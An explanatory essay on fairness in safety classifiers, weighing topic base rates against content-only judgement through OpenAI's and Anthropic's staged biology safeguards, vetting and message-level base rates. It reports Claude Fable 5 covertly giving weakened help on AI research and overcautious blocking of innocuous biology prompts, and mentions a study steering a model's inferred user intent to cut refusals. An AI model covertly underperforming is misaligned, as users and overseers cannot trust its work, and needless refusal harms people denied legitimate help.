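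In practice, it is difficult to equalise scores within symmetric pairs without also doing so within asymmetric ones. Garg and colleagues tried applying the penalty only to harmless comments, where they expected few asymmetric pairs. This made little difference, as the gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029. The classifier was therefore giving similar scores to both comments in many pairs that deserved different ones. It had learned to represent the identity terms as near-synonyms, and did so in toxic comments too.

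In *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022) generated a wider range of sentence pairs, partly with the language model GPT-3, and asked crowdworkers whether a toxicity classifier should treat the two sentences in each pair alike. The workers said it should for more than 75 per cent of the pairs. The researchers then trained a second model on these answers to filter the remaining pairs, and used the approved pairs to train the toxicity classifier.

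In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to language models' answers. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender. They labelled each pair by whether the difference affects what a correct answer requires, following a policy they developed with domain experts. A question about cancer screening may need different answers for a man and a woman, while a question about a tax form probably does not. They trained the models to answer consistently only where the difference was irrelevant. This reduced unwanted differences while preserving answer quality, and the models still adapted their answers where race or gender mattered.

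### Who decides which statements are similar

Individual fairness can't be applied until somebody decides how far apart two statements are, and that person can count topic as part of the distance. In the example of the two religions, an operator could set the distance at 0.15 instead of 0.02 because comments about Muslims are more often abusive. The scores of 0.30 and 0.45 would then satisfy the condition exactly. The formula is therefore compatible with both topic priors and content-only judgement. The content-only view depends on the further claim that a topic's base rate is not a relevant difference between two statements.

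Fleisher argues that any measure of similarity depends on moral judgements of this kind. He imagines two universities. One favours white applicants because racism on campus and in the job market makes them more likely to succeed, while the other adds points to black applicants' test scores to correct for bias in the test and unequal access to preparation. Each can choose a measure under which it treats similar people similarly, so individual fairness cannot explain why the first policy is worse. Eva considers measuring similarity by whatever features best predict the outcome. If two groups have different base rates, group membership is itself predictive, and so are many features correlated with it. A safety classifier that measured similarity this way would again be using topic base rates.

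Other critics doubt that society could agree on a measure of similarity between people. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) calls similarity an "essentially contested construct" and criticises Dwork and colleagues for playing this down when they suggest using the best approximation that society agrees on. *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (2022) proves that designers of scoring systems can manipulate individual fairness, and argues that it offers very little protection under some measures.

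Dwork and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They wanted the measure to be public and open to revision, and they expected that a regulator or other outside body would usually impose it, or a civil rights organisation would propose it. An operator could then still count a religion's base rate as a difference between two posts, but would have to defend that choice to the people it affects.

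Another reply is to derive the measure from human judgements, as Dorner and colleagues did. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019) describes how to approximate a measure by asking a fair-minded arbiter a limited number of questions about who resembles whom. Fleisher points out that people share biases, and that averaging many judgements removes random errors but not shared ones. If most crowdworkers find a remark more threatening when it concerns Muslims, the measure will reproduce that bias. He recommends checking the results for whole groups as well.

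Fleisher also doubts that a single number can capture similarity when the values have no common scale, such as intellectual achievement and service to a community. This is less of a problem for the projects by Dorner and by Demir, which require only a judgment of whether two texts deserve the same treatment.

The objection is weaker for moderation than for college admissions, because a platform normally has a written policy that lists what makes a statement harmful. Two statements can count as similar if they match on everything in the list. Writing the policy required moral judgements, but topic priors rely on the same judgements, since measuring a topic's base rate requires a definition of harm. The remaining dispute is whether to add the base rate to the list.

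Users can also check a classifier's decisions by comparing two statements. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* that any failure of individual fairness should leave finite evidence. Two matching posts with different outcomes would be such evidence. To show that a topic's base rate was wrong, a user would need a labelled sample of everyone's posts on the topic.

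Eva would replace the individual condition with a group condition, which requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. He accepts that this test alone would miss some injustices. If a classifier swapped the scores of a harmless post and an abusive one on the same topic, the topic's average would stay the same. Eva would rely on other group measures, such as error rates, to catch such swaps if they happened often, but those measures would do little to help the writer of the harmless post if it happened only once.

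### The burden on people who discuss a topic

The argument from speech is that errors caused by topic base rates fall on people who can't remove the subject from a post as they usually could an insult. Researchers on the Wikipedia Detox project, which studied abuse in discussions among Wikipedia's editors, worried that a toxicity model would score posts on breastfeeding forums as toxic. Words for body parts are common in sexual insults, and members of these forums can hardly avoid them.

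When a classifier uses topic base rates, wrongful flags fall most heavily on people who often write about a suspect topic. Suppose a classifier flags 4 per cent of harmless posts in general, but 12 per cent on one topic because of its base rate. Someone who writes 50 harmless posts a year on assorted subjects can expect two to be flagged, while someone who writes all 50 on that topic can expect six. The people who write most about a disease or a religion are likely to include patients, doctors and believers. A count of total errors does not show that the same people are flagged repeatedly.

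Using base rates also makes the removal of harmless posts depend on what other people write. If abusive users flood a topic, its base rate of abuse rises, and an operator who updates the prior will remove more harmless posts on it. Abusive users could do this deliberately to silence a group they dislike.

Douek's point that every policy wrongs somebody does not fully answer this argument. She addresses how many errors to accept and of which kind, while this argument concerns errors that fall repeatedly on the same people. But the argument applies only when the prior makes a classifier stricter. In the earlier example with two topics, the prior spared writers on the less risky topic without leaving good-faith writers on the riskier one worse off. Someone who cares mainly about burdens on speech could accept a prior that only makes a classifier more lenient. Such a prior would still violate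 individual fairness, since two equally alarming statements would get different scores.

### Ambiguous statements

Judging content alone works least well when the wording does not show whether a statement is harmful. If a student, a vaccine researcher and an attacker ask the same question about viral mutations, individual fairness requires that all three get the same score, but it does not determine what that score should be.

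If the wording is equally common in harmful and harmless statements, the score is the base rate the operator started with. An operator who uses the rate for all traffic instead of the topic's own still judges the writer by other people's statements, only from a larger and less relevant set.

Ignoring the group can also cause mistakes that harm its members. Dwork and colleagues imagine a minority whose most talented students go into science and engineering, while the majority's go into finance. An organisation that recruits economists from both groups will miss the most talented minority students, even though it applies the same rule to everyone. A classifier that ignores how virologists normally talk may similarly mistake routine work for a threat.

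Someone who holds the content-only view can accept a narrower base rate. The operator would estimate how often this particular question, in any wording, is harmful, rather than how often questions about virology are. The score would then depend on what the writer asked, though it would still rely on other people's conduct. There may also be too few examples to estimate the rate. If one such question in a thousand is harmful, an operator who labelled a thousand would expect to find one harmful case. To get a usable estimate, the operator would have to include similar questions, then questions similar to those, until the group was hard to distinguish from a topic.

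## How AI companies combine topic and content

A staged system uses topic to select statements for closer examination and content to determine which of those to block. A classifier that needs little compute screens every statement and passes any about a risky subject to a slower, more capable classifier, which makes the blocking decision.

OpenAI built a system of this kind for biology in 2025. Anthropic started in June 2026 by blocking nearly the whole subject, a much blunter approach, and has since narrowed the block.

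### OpenAI's topic classifier and monitor

In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web, run code and carry out tasks for a user. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but took precautions as if the model could. The precautions include two classifiers that cover all of the agent's traffic: users' messages, calls to outside tools and final answers.

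The topic classifier is fast and checks only whether a piece of text concerns biology. If it does, the text goes to the monitor, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem before answering). The monitor assigns the text to a category in a taxonomy of biological threats, and that category determines whether the user sees it. OpenAI was also building a programme to give vetted users fuller answers.

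| Category | What it covers | Ordinary users get it? | Vetted users get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | Help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use, such as optimising an attack | No | No |
| High-risk dual use | Practical help with designing, modifying or growing a self-replicating agent such as a virus, even for a vaccine | No | Yes |
| Low-risk dual use | General explanations that would not directly enable laboratory work | Yes | Yes |

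The monitor assesses what an answer would let someone do, not the asker's intent. A vaccine researcher and an attacker who ask the same high-risk question get the same result, as individual fairness requires, but this means the researcher doesn't get an answer.

OpenAI tested the two classifiers separately. Recall is the share of target material that a classifier catches, or 1 minus the false negative rate.

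| Classifier | What it has to find | Test material | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Text about biology | Resembles ordinary traffic | 0.960 | 0.737 |
| Monitor | High-risk or weapons-related biology | Deliberately hard examples | 0.838 | 0.647 |

About a quarter of the messages the topic classifier passes on have nothing to do with biology, but these mistakes do little harm because the monitor can clear them. If 20,000 of a million messages concerned biology, the classifier would pass on 19,200 of them and about 6,850 on other subjects, so the monitor would check about 26,000 messages instead of a million. The monitor can't correct the classifier's misses, because it never receives those messages. OpenAI therefore set the classifier's threshold to catch at least 95 per cent of biology text.

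It is tempting to multiply the two recall figures and conclude that the whole system catches 80 per cent of dangerous text. The system's recall is indeed a product, but of two other quantities:

recall = share of dangerous text passed on × share of that text the monitor blocks

The 0.960 figure is for all biology text, presumably almost all of it harmless, and dangerous text may be easier or harder to recognise as biology. The 0.838 figure comes from a test set that OpenAI filled with borderline cases and with examples that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, so the monitor would probably do better on typical dangerous requests. But a determined attacker would not send typical requests, so the monitor's average performance on live traffic could make the system look safer than it is.

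Multiplying the precision figures makes even less sense. The topic classifier's precision is the share of its selections that concern biology, whether or not they are dangerous. The monitor's precision depends on the share of dangerous items in its test set. That share is surely much lower in live traffic, which would reduce precision. But most harmless biology is also much easier to recognise than the borderline cases in the test, which would raise it. The published figures do not show which effect is larger.

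OpenAI acknowledges that it favoured recall over precision and that the system will sometimes block safe uses. It hired 16 testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety to try to elicit dangerous answers from the agent. The testers also reported 25 cases in which the agent seemed needlessly cautious about safe biology. Some of that caution may have come from the agent itself, which OpenAI had trained to withhold detailed help on dual-use subjects.

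### What the topic stage is for

If the monitor needed no computing time, OpenAI could apply it to every message and drop the topic classifier. Most decisions would stay the same, and the monitor would also check the 4 per cent of biology text that the topic classifier misses. Topic in a staged system is therefore mainly a way to save computing time. This makes staging easier to reconcile with content-only judgement than a topic prior, which would change scores even with unlimited computing time.

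In a two-stage system, the first classifier, which takes less computation, does not have to use topic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that protects against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first classifier flags suspicious exchanges on any subject and passes them to a more accurate one. In an early version, about 10 per cent of traffic was passed on. Together with newer models and some engineering changes, this two-stage design cut the computation to less than a fifth of what a single large classifier had needed.

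The researchers ran the final version on live traffic without letting it affect users. It flagged 0.05 per cent of traffic, or one exchange in 2,000, compared with a published rate of 0.38 per cent for its predecessor. Even so, if one exchange in 100,000 were harmful, at most 2 per cent of its flags would be correct.

Staging does not remove the unequal burden on people who write about a risky subject. If a monitor wrongly blocks 1 per cent of harmless biology questions, a teacher who asks 500 of them a year will lose about five answers. Someone who asks 500 questions about cookery will lose almost none, because the monitor rarely checks them. This burden, unlike the one from a topic prior, doesn't grow when other people misuse the topic, and the operator can reduce it by improving the monitor.

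### Why Anthropic blocked almost all biology

Until Claude Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026, Anthropic's classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. In the launch announcement, Anthropic doubted that this was still enough, because it was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with very risky research and because its models had become much better at real scientific work. For example, it tested how well Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, could predict the effect of a genetic change on the assembly of a virus's outer shell. The virus was a harmless type that researchers use to deliver gene therapies. Mythos 5 beat specialised protein models without specific training for the task, and the same skill could help somebody design a dangerous virus.

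A narrow filter works only if dangerous requests look dangerous, and in biology they often don't. As Anthropic later explained, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research on components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A capable attacker can present a weapons project as vaccine or drug research. Anthropic also cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

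The company launched the model with the broad block, which also covered most of chemistry, rather than wait for a more precise classifier. It estimated that waiting would have delayed general access by weeks or months for the sake of one subject. Claude Opus 4.8 answered the blocked requests, and the user saw a notice. A user whose request was wrongly blocked therefore usually still got an answer, though a worse one.

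Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for requests that its classifier blocks, even though they are very likely harmless, because they are too close to dual-use work. At launch, the margin covered most of the subject. A margin makes sense when a classifier is imprecise and missing a harmful request is much worse than blocking a harmless one. It can shrink as the classifier becomes more precise.

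### The complaints and the August rewrite

In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reported criticism that was mostly about a different restriction. Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened help with some AI research without telling the user. Anthropic apologised and made that safeguard visible, as the ones for biology and cybersecurity already were. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called its safeguards in general "a little too trigger-happy".

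Complaints about biology came from people working in the subject and in related fields. The press report *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory for Genomic Medicine, as saying that the model treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. Another user asked Anthropic to allow work on management software for laboratories that do no research. These are individual reports, not tests, but they fit Anthropic's expectation of many false positives.

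Anthropic said at launch that all of Fable 5's safeguards together affected fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Some groups of users could still have been affected much more often than others. If biologists accounted for 2 per cent of sessions, for example, the classifier could have rerouted all their sessions while the total stayed below 5 per cent.

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a user can trigger a block with text that somebody else wrote. After a switch, the conversation stays with the weaker model unless the user changes it back. To disrupt coordinated attacks, Anthropic also charges users for biology requests that the classifier blocks before the model produces any output. It says that biology is among the categories with the lowest false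 positive rates as of September 2026.

To narrow the block, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, describing harmless uses in more detail. It consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training examples from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. Since the update in August 2026, Fable 5 can help users interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms and study biology, and give health professionals more support with clinical work. Dual-use requests, such as those about virology, still go to a weaker model, which by the time of the update was Claude Opus 5.

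Anthropic has described the improvement in two ways. In August it said that all biology-related switches had fallen by about 85 per cent in its tests. Its *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, applies the figure only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the August description is right, Anthropic was willing to answer, two months later, about six of every seven biology-related requests that the launch classifier rerouted. If the September description is right, the figure does not measure how much the classifier interferes with advanced work.

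After the rewrite, Anthropic's policy looked much more like OpenAI's. Both companies let ordinary users ask about everyday biology, withhold their strongest help with dual-use work, and offer more to vetted professionals. Fable 5.1 kept this arrangement, as did Fable 5.2, released in November 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards that block or limit it in risky areas, while Mythos is available only to vetted organisations.

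### How severity can justify blocking a topic

In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) presented the company's choice as a trade-off between allowing access and preventing catastrophe. The cost rule can show when prevention should take priority by setting the threshold at F / (F + M), where F is the harm from a false positive and M is the harm from a miss.

These figures are invented. Suppose that a biological attack would cause a trillion dollars in damage, and that answering one harmful request with the stronger model instead of the weaker one raises the chance of an attack by one in a million. Each miss then costs a million dollars on average. Suppose also that a harmless user who gets the weaker model's answer loses a dollar's worth of help. The threshold for using the weaker model is then a 1 / 1,000,001 chance that the request is harmful, or about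 one in a million.

If one biology request in 100,000 is harmful, the average request's risk is ten times the threshold. Blocking the whole topic is then better than answering everything, even though almost all the requests are harmless. Such a block need not treat users as suspects, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* states that encountering one does not by itself mean that a user has broken the rules.

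But a company can also use a classifier that judges content within the topic. The table compares the expected costs for 100,000 requests, one of which is harmful. Both classifiers wrongly block 2 per cent of harmless requests.

| Policy | Cost to harmless users | Expected cost of misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Block the whole topic | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
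| Use a classifier that misses 20 per cent of harmful requests | $2,000 | $200,000 | $202,000 |
| Use a classifier that misses 5 per cent of harmful requests | $2,000 | $50,000 | $52,000 |

With errors weighted this way, blocking the topic is better than using the weaker classifier but worse than using the stronger one. The two policies perform equally well when the classifier misses slightly less than 10 per cent of harmful requests. OpenAI's monitor missed 16 per cent of its deliberately hard examples, so a monitor that did no better on real attacks would be worse than blocking the whole topic. Severity can therefore justify a topic rule, but only until a classifier can separate harmful requests from harmless ones well enough. This fits Anthropic's move from a broad block to a narrower one once it had a better classifier.

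### Objections to the calculation

The result depends on numbers nobody knows. If answering a harmful request raises the chance of an attack by one in a billion instead of one in a million, a miss costs $1,000. Answering all 100,000 requests then has an expected cost of $1,000, while blocking them still costs $100,000, so the company should answer them all. No record of past attacks with AI help is large enough to show which figure is closer. Tests like the one on viral shells show that a model has a relevant skill, but estimating the probability of an attack from that skill takes a lot of guesswork. Anthropic's announcements give no figure for either cost.

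A company that waits for good estimates of a catastrophe may get them too late, but if it can simply assume a large enough catastrophe, it can justify blocking almost any subject. It would help if companies published the range of estimates they consider plausible and said what evidence would lead them to lift a block. Anthropic's promise to narrow its safeguards as they improve partly does this, because outsiders can ask whether the safeguards have improved.

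A second weakness is the assumption that every harmless user loses only a dollar's worth of help. That may be about right for someone curious about measles, but it is too low for a drug developer. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 helped the company's protein experts do parts of drug design about ten times faster, and that the work produced strong candidates for nine of 14 targets. Anthropic also reported that nearly half of the proteins Mythos 5.1 designed attached to their targets in lab tests, compared with a typical 10 to 15 per cent in the field.

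Suppose one in 50 harmless requests comes from a researcher who loses $1,000 of value when blocked, while everyone else still loses $1. The average cost of a false positive rises to about $21. Blocking 100,000 requests then costs about $2.1 million, more than twice the expected cost of answering them all. A small group of people doing valuable work can therefore reverse the conclusion. Their work may also include vaccines and treatments that would reduce the damage from an attack. Counting only users' losses leaves out this benefit.

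The loss is smaller if the weaker model is nearly as good. In one of Anthropic's protein design tests, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1 per cent and the cheaper Opus 5.5 scored 82.6 per cent with its safeguards off. If that gap were typical, a researcher would lose little by using Opus 5.5, but so would an attacker, and the block would prevent less harm. In practice, both would also face Opus 5.5's safeguards.

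### Using information about the user

A classifier can't distinguish a vaccine researcher from an attacker who asks the same question by topic or wording, but information about the user might help. If half of researchers and 1 per cent of attackers would pass a vetting process, passing has a likelihood ratio of 1 to 50. That lowers the probability that the user is an attacker from a base rate of one in 100,000 to one in five million. This is below the one-in-a-million threshold in the earlier example, so the company should answer users who pass.

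Vetting of this kind predates Fable 5. Under an earlier safeguards plan, Anthropic exempted some users from its classifiers after manually checking whether their organisation was legitimate, whether they complied with its policies and how well they protected information. OpenAI planned a programme for biodefence and the life sciences in which it would consider biosafety controls, security and the intended use.

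Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Mythos with safeguards designed for research and development. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had worked with the US government to enroll the first participants. By November, life scientists could apply for advanced capabilities in Mythos 5.2. A parallel Cyber Verification Program serves people who defend computer systems.

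AI companies also use evidence from users' behaviour over time. OpenAI's analysis of how somebody might make a biological weapon suggests that the person would need to question a model for weeks or months. The purpose of an ambiguous question about a virus may become clear when it is one of 200 from the same account. OpenAI therefore scans conversations for signs of misuse, has experts on biological threats review some of them, and bans accounts. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic began to require that all traffic on its most capable models be stored for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. Users lose some privacy when companies collect this kind of evidence, but not when a classifier judges one statement at a time.

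Even detailed information about a user may leave their intent unclear. McPhillips (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, described a report in which Anthropic identified about 35 potentially concerning research efforts over 30 days. Anthropic could not say whether any of the people it had identified meant harm. The users in the report's five case studies were working scientists, so a process that checks only whether an applicant is a real scientist would have passed all five. One had asked for help with a grant application for research on how easily the chikungunya virus spreads and evades immunity. All five had got around regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work. But a scientist in a restricted region might hide their location simply to get access, so evasion is weaker evidence of a weapons project than it first appears.

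Vetting also doesn't help legitimate users who have no institution to vouch for them or who live in a country where access isn't offered. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, although Anthropic said it was working with the government to extend access abroad. Until that happens, a virologist outside the US who asks Fable about a dual-use problem will usually get the weaker model's answer, even if they have good reasons for asking.

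## Does the content of a statement make its topic irrelevant?

Anyone who reads a question about viral mutations can see that it concerns virology, so naming the topic tells them nothing new. Once a perfect classifier has read a statement, the topic no longer matters. This supports content-only judgement less than it might seem to.

In probability theory, one fact screens off another if knowing it makes the other useless for a prediction. Dark clouds predict a wet pavement, but someone who already knows whether it has rained learns nothing more about the pavement from the clouds. A statement's text screens off its topic in the same way:

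P(harm | text, topic) = P(harm | text)

Suppose 500 people send the same question about virology and five of them mean harm. The probability that any one of them means harm is 1 per cent. Taking the topic into account as well doesn't change that probability, because all 500 people are already asking about virology.

The equation holds only if the text reveals the topic. "Send them all back" could refer to refugees or to faulty toasters, and only the rest of the conversation shows which. Knowing the topic would help here, but so would giving the classifier the whole conversation.

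The correct answer still depends on the topic base rate, since Bayes' rule starts from that rate and then adjusts for the wording. A perfect classifier has already learned the rate from seeing which statements turned out to be harmful, so adding a topic prior to its score would make the score worse. Because the score already includes the base rate, it also isn't the score that supporters of content-only judgement want.

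### Counting the topic twice

If a classifier's score already reflects a statement's topic, an operator who adjusts it for the topic's base rate counts the same evidence twice. Suppose that 1 per cent of all statements are harmful, that 10 per cent of statements on one topic are harmful, and that a statement's wording has a likelihood ratio of 20 within that topic. As in the earlier example, the correct probability of harm is 69 per cent. A classifier that learned from ordinary traffic may already give this score. If the operator then multiplies the odds by 11 because the topic is riskier than average, the score rises to 96 per cent, although 31 of every 100 such statements are harmless.

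Other classifiers do need the adjustment. If half the training examples on every topic are harmful, the classifier can't learn that some topics are riskier than others.

| Training data | Score before adjustment | Score after adjustment | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 69% | 96% | 69% |
| Half harmful on every topic | 95% | 69% | 69% |

Double counting also makes a classifier too lenient on topics with low base rates. With a base rate of 0.1 per cent and the same likelihood ratio, the correct probability is 2 per cent, but a classifier that counts the topic twice estimates 0.2 per cent.

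Many classifiers probably fall between these two cases, having learned only some of the difference between topics. An operator can check by labelling a random sample from the topic. If 10 per cent of the sample is harmful and the average score is also 10 per cent, the scores already include the base rate. If the average score is 6 per cent, the operator should correct only the remaining gap. Shrinking scores towards the topic mean can still help an imperfect classifier, but training may already have pulled uncertain scores towards that mean, so the operator should take care not to correct for it twice.

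### When people use a base rate they should ignore

People make a related mistake when they use a group's base rate to answer a question that requires ignoring it. Three psychologists at Harvard and MIT published a series of experiments on such questions in 2017, with 5,138 participants in all.

In the main scenario, a charity invites medical professionals to an event based only on whether they are doctors or nurses. Doctors are likely to be invited and nurses are not. More men than women will be invited because more of the doctors are men, but profession screens off gender, meaning that once somebody knows a person's profession, learning their gender doesn't change the chance that they were invited. Each participant rated how likely two people of the same profession but different genders were to be invited, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely). The two ratings should have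 been equal.

| Person | Average rating, original scenario | Average rating, revised scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Male nurse | 3.70 | 4.46 |
| Female nurse | 5.58 | 4.61 |
| Male doctor | 6.18 | 5.76 |
| Female doctor | 4.36 | 5.51 |

In the original scenario, participants thought a male nurse was less likely to be invited than a female nurse, and a female doctor less likely than a male doctor. The psychologists called this error base-rate intrusion and found it again in scenarios about race, nationality and age.

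Participants also rated the female nurse above the female doctor, although the scenario favoured doctors. Some may have been judging how typical a female nurse is instead of how likely the charity was to invite her. The psychologists repeated the experiment with a comprehension check and got the same pattern, but they also considered that people might be confusing what they knew with what they had to predict.

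The revised scenario differed from the original in three ways. It no longer said that more men than women would receive invitations, it left out which professions men and women tend to have, and it described the people as distinct individuals, so that participants could see exactly what they knew about each one. Together these changes removed the difference between the nurses and nearly all of the difference between the doctors. Making only one or two of the changes reduced the error but did not remove it.

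Prejudice alone does not explain the results. In a parallel scenario, a factory kept spoons only if they were intact. Participants thought the factory was less likely to keep a plastic spoon than a metal one, even when both were intact or both were broken, and the three changes did not correct this.

The findings may matter for platforms that use topic to choose which posts go to human reviewers. A reviewer who knows that a post came from a high-risk queue might judge it more harshly, even after reading it. This is a guess, since nobody in these experiments judged posts. A platform could test it by giving the same posts to two groups of reviewers and telling only one group why it selected those posts.

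Ignoring the group is statistically correct only when the other evidence is decisive. In *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others*, Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2018) studied a case where it isn't. They told 199 people that a man and a woman had each performed surgery and asked who was more likely to be a doctor. Nurses also do some surgery, such as removing skin cancers, and more doctors are men, so the man is slightly more likely to be a doctor. But 93 per cent of participants said the two were equally likely. They gave a person who chose the man an average of 2.28 out of 7 for fairness, justice, accuracy and intelligence. When other participants had to estimate the probabilities themselves, they also gave the man a higher probability of being a doctor.

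The disapproval depended on the job. When the question was about butchers, firefighters or construction workers, at least a third of participants agreed that the man was more likely to have the job, and they did not strongly condemn someone who said so. How offensive people find a base rate is therefore a poor guide to its statistical relevance, though it may better predict how users would react if they learned that a classifier was using one.

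### Three meanings of "harmful"

Whether a statement's text is enough to classify it depends on what the operator means by "harmful". The word can describe what the statement says, what its author intends, or what is likely to happen as a result.

| Meaning of "harmful" | The text settles it | The text does not settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A property of the words | A post that calls a religious group vermin, under a rule against dehumanising comparisons | A joke that depends on a song the reader may not know |
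| The author's intent | A question about how to carve a knife in order to kill one's sister | A question about which household chemicals are dangerous to mix |
| The likely consequence | An instruction to delay a hospital's switch to emergency power | A request to scan private code for security flaws |

Under the first meaning, the rule concerns what a statement says, so a careful reader can usually decide from the statement alone. A topic prior would be a poor substitute for reading it. The classifier prompt in *Paved with True Intents* (2026) makes this kind of distinction, treating a request about a sensitive topic as usually safe and one that promotes or enables the harm as harmful.

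Intent is harder to judge because it is a state of mind and not a feature of a text, as Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Unappreciated Role of Intent in Algorithmic Moderation of Social Media Content*. The intent that matters may also be that of the person who shared a post, not the person who wrote it. Platforms still refer to intent in their rules. In the policies that Wang and colleagues collected, Instagram may allow hateful material that someone shares to challenge it, and asks users to make this purpose clear. The toxicity classifier ToxicBert flagged a threat to kill somebody for leaving the dishes again, which most people would take as a complaint about housework.

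The grading instructions in OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) allow for this uncertainty by classing a user's intent as definitely benign, unclear or definitely malicious. A model's answer can also depend on the intent it infers. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026), researchers altered a model's internal representation of the user's intent, and its refusal rate on the same harmful requests fell from 98 to 62 per cent.

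In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) argue that a classifier should judge a request by what the answer would likely enable, because attackers can hide their purpose. They give the example of two requests to find passwords in a company's cloud storage, download them and erase the logs. Three leading models refused one and complied with the other, although only the introductions differed.

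But a stated purpose is still evidence, and a harmful purpose is stronger evidence than a harmless one. An attacker can easily claim to be a security tester, while few innocent people say that they are planning a murder. A classifier can reasonably give a confession much more weight than a reassurance. It will miss attackers who don't confess, so it also needs to assess what the answer would enable.

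Even when the text leaves intent or consequences uncertain, a classifier cannot use the topic to distinguish harmful senders from harmless ones. It needs information from outside the text, such as who the sender is or where they posted.

### The same slur from different authors

Reclaimed slurs show how much the author can matter. These are insults that members of the targeted group have adopted among themselves, often as a sign of solidarity. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied slurs against Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women. For each slur, annotators from the targeted group read 100 online texts and said whether they would want a moderation model to report each one as hate speech. They judged every text twice, first supposing that the author belonged to the group, then that the author did not.

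Annotators tended to report fewer texts containing slurs against Black and LGBTQIA+ people when they thought the author belonged to the targeted group, but this was not the case for the slur against women. When annotators considered a text derogatory, the author's identity made little difference, so the wording was sometimes enough for them to decide whether to report it.

The researchers also compared these answers with scores from Google's Perspective API, an automated tool that rates comments for toxicity and attacks on identity. The tool has no information about who wrote a text, so it gives the same score in both cases. The table shows the average gap between its score and the share of annotators who would report the text, where 0 means perfect agreement.

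| Group the slur targets | Author supposed to be a member | Author supposed to be an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| LGBTQIA+ people | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Women | 0.18 | 0.22 |

For the slur against Black people, the tool's scores were much closer to how annotators judged its use by outsiders than its use by Black people. No text containing that slur scored below 0.40. A Black user writing to friends could therefore get a score appropriate for a stranger's insult.

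Only 21 people completed the study's task, each working on one slur, and the researchers recruited them through organisations for people in AI. The annotators agreed little on whether to report a text, with scores from −0.06 to 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Knowing who wrote a text would therefore not be enough to settle whether it was hateful.

A classifier without information about the author has to average over the people who might have written the text. In an invented example, 10 per cent of annotators would report a text if a member of the group wrote it, and 80 per cent would report it if an outsider did. The best single estimate of the share who would report it is 17 per cent on a forum where members write 90 per cent of such texts, and 66 per cent on a forum where they write 20 per cent. The estimates differ because the likely authors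 differ, even though the topic and words are the same.

An operator could improve the estimate by guessing each author's race or sexuality from other data. Chance and colleagues oppose this because it would support surveillance. Their objection seems right to me, partly because the users whom the guess is meant to protect would have to give up their privacy to benefit from it.

### Everyone who might send the same message

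For an ambiguous statement, a classifier can use the message-level base rate, which is the share of harmful cases among people who would send the same message. This rate is narrower than the topic base rate, which is the average of the message-level rates, weighted by how often people send each message.

The figures below are invented and describe 10,000 requests about virology.

| Request | Number sent | Number harmful | Base rate |
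|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about viruses | 7,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Routine laboratory methods | 2,900 | 3 | 0.1% |
| Which mutations let a virus infect a new host | 100 | 7 | 7% |
| All virology requests | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% |

The topic base rate is about right for laboratory methods, but it is too high for basic facts and 70 times too low for the question about mutations. A classifier that started from the topic rate would have to use the wording to correct these errors.

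In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models, the company asks Claude to use message-level base rates by imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message and choosing the best response to all of them. This exercise applies to Claude's own decisions about what to answer, not to the separate classifiers that screen biology requests. If the users ask which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when mixed, most are probably curious or worried about safety. The information is also easy to find and useful to know, so Claude can explain what not to mix. Anthropic wants Claude to be more hesitant if the users ask for detailed instructions for making dangerous gases at home.

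The exercise differs from a topic prior because it can give the two messages different starting probabilities. A topic prior would give them the same one, since both are about dangerous household gases. The exercise also excludes people who write about chemistry but would never send either message.

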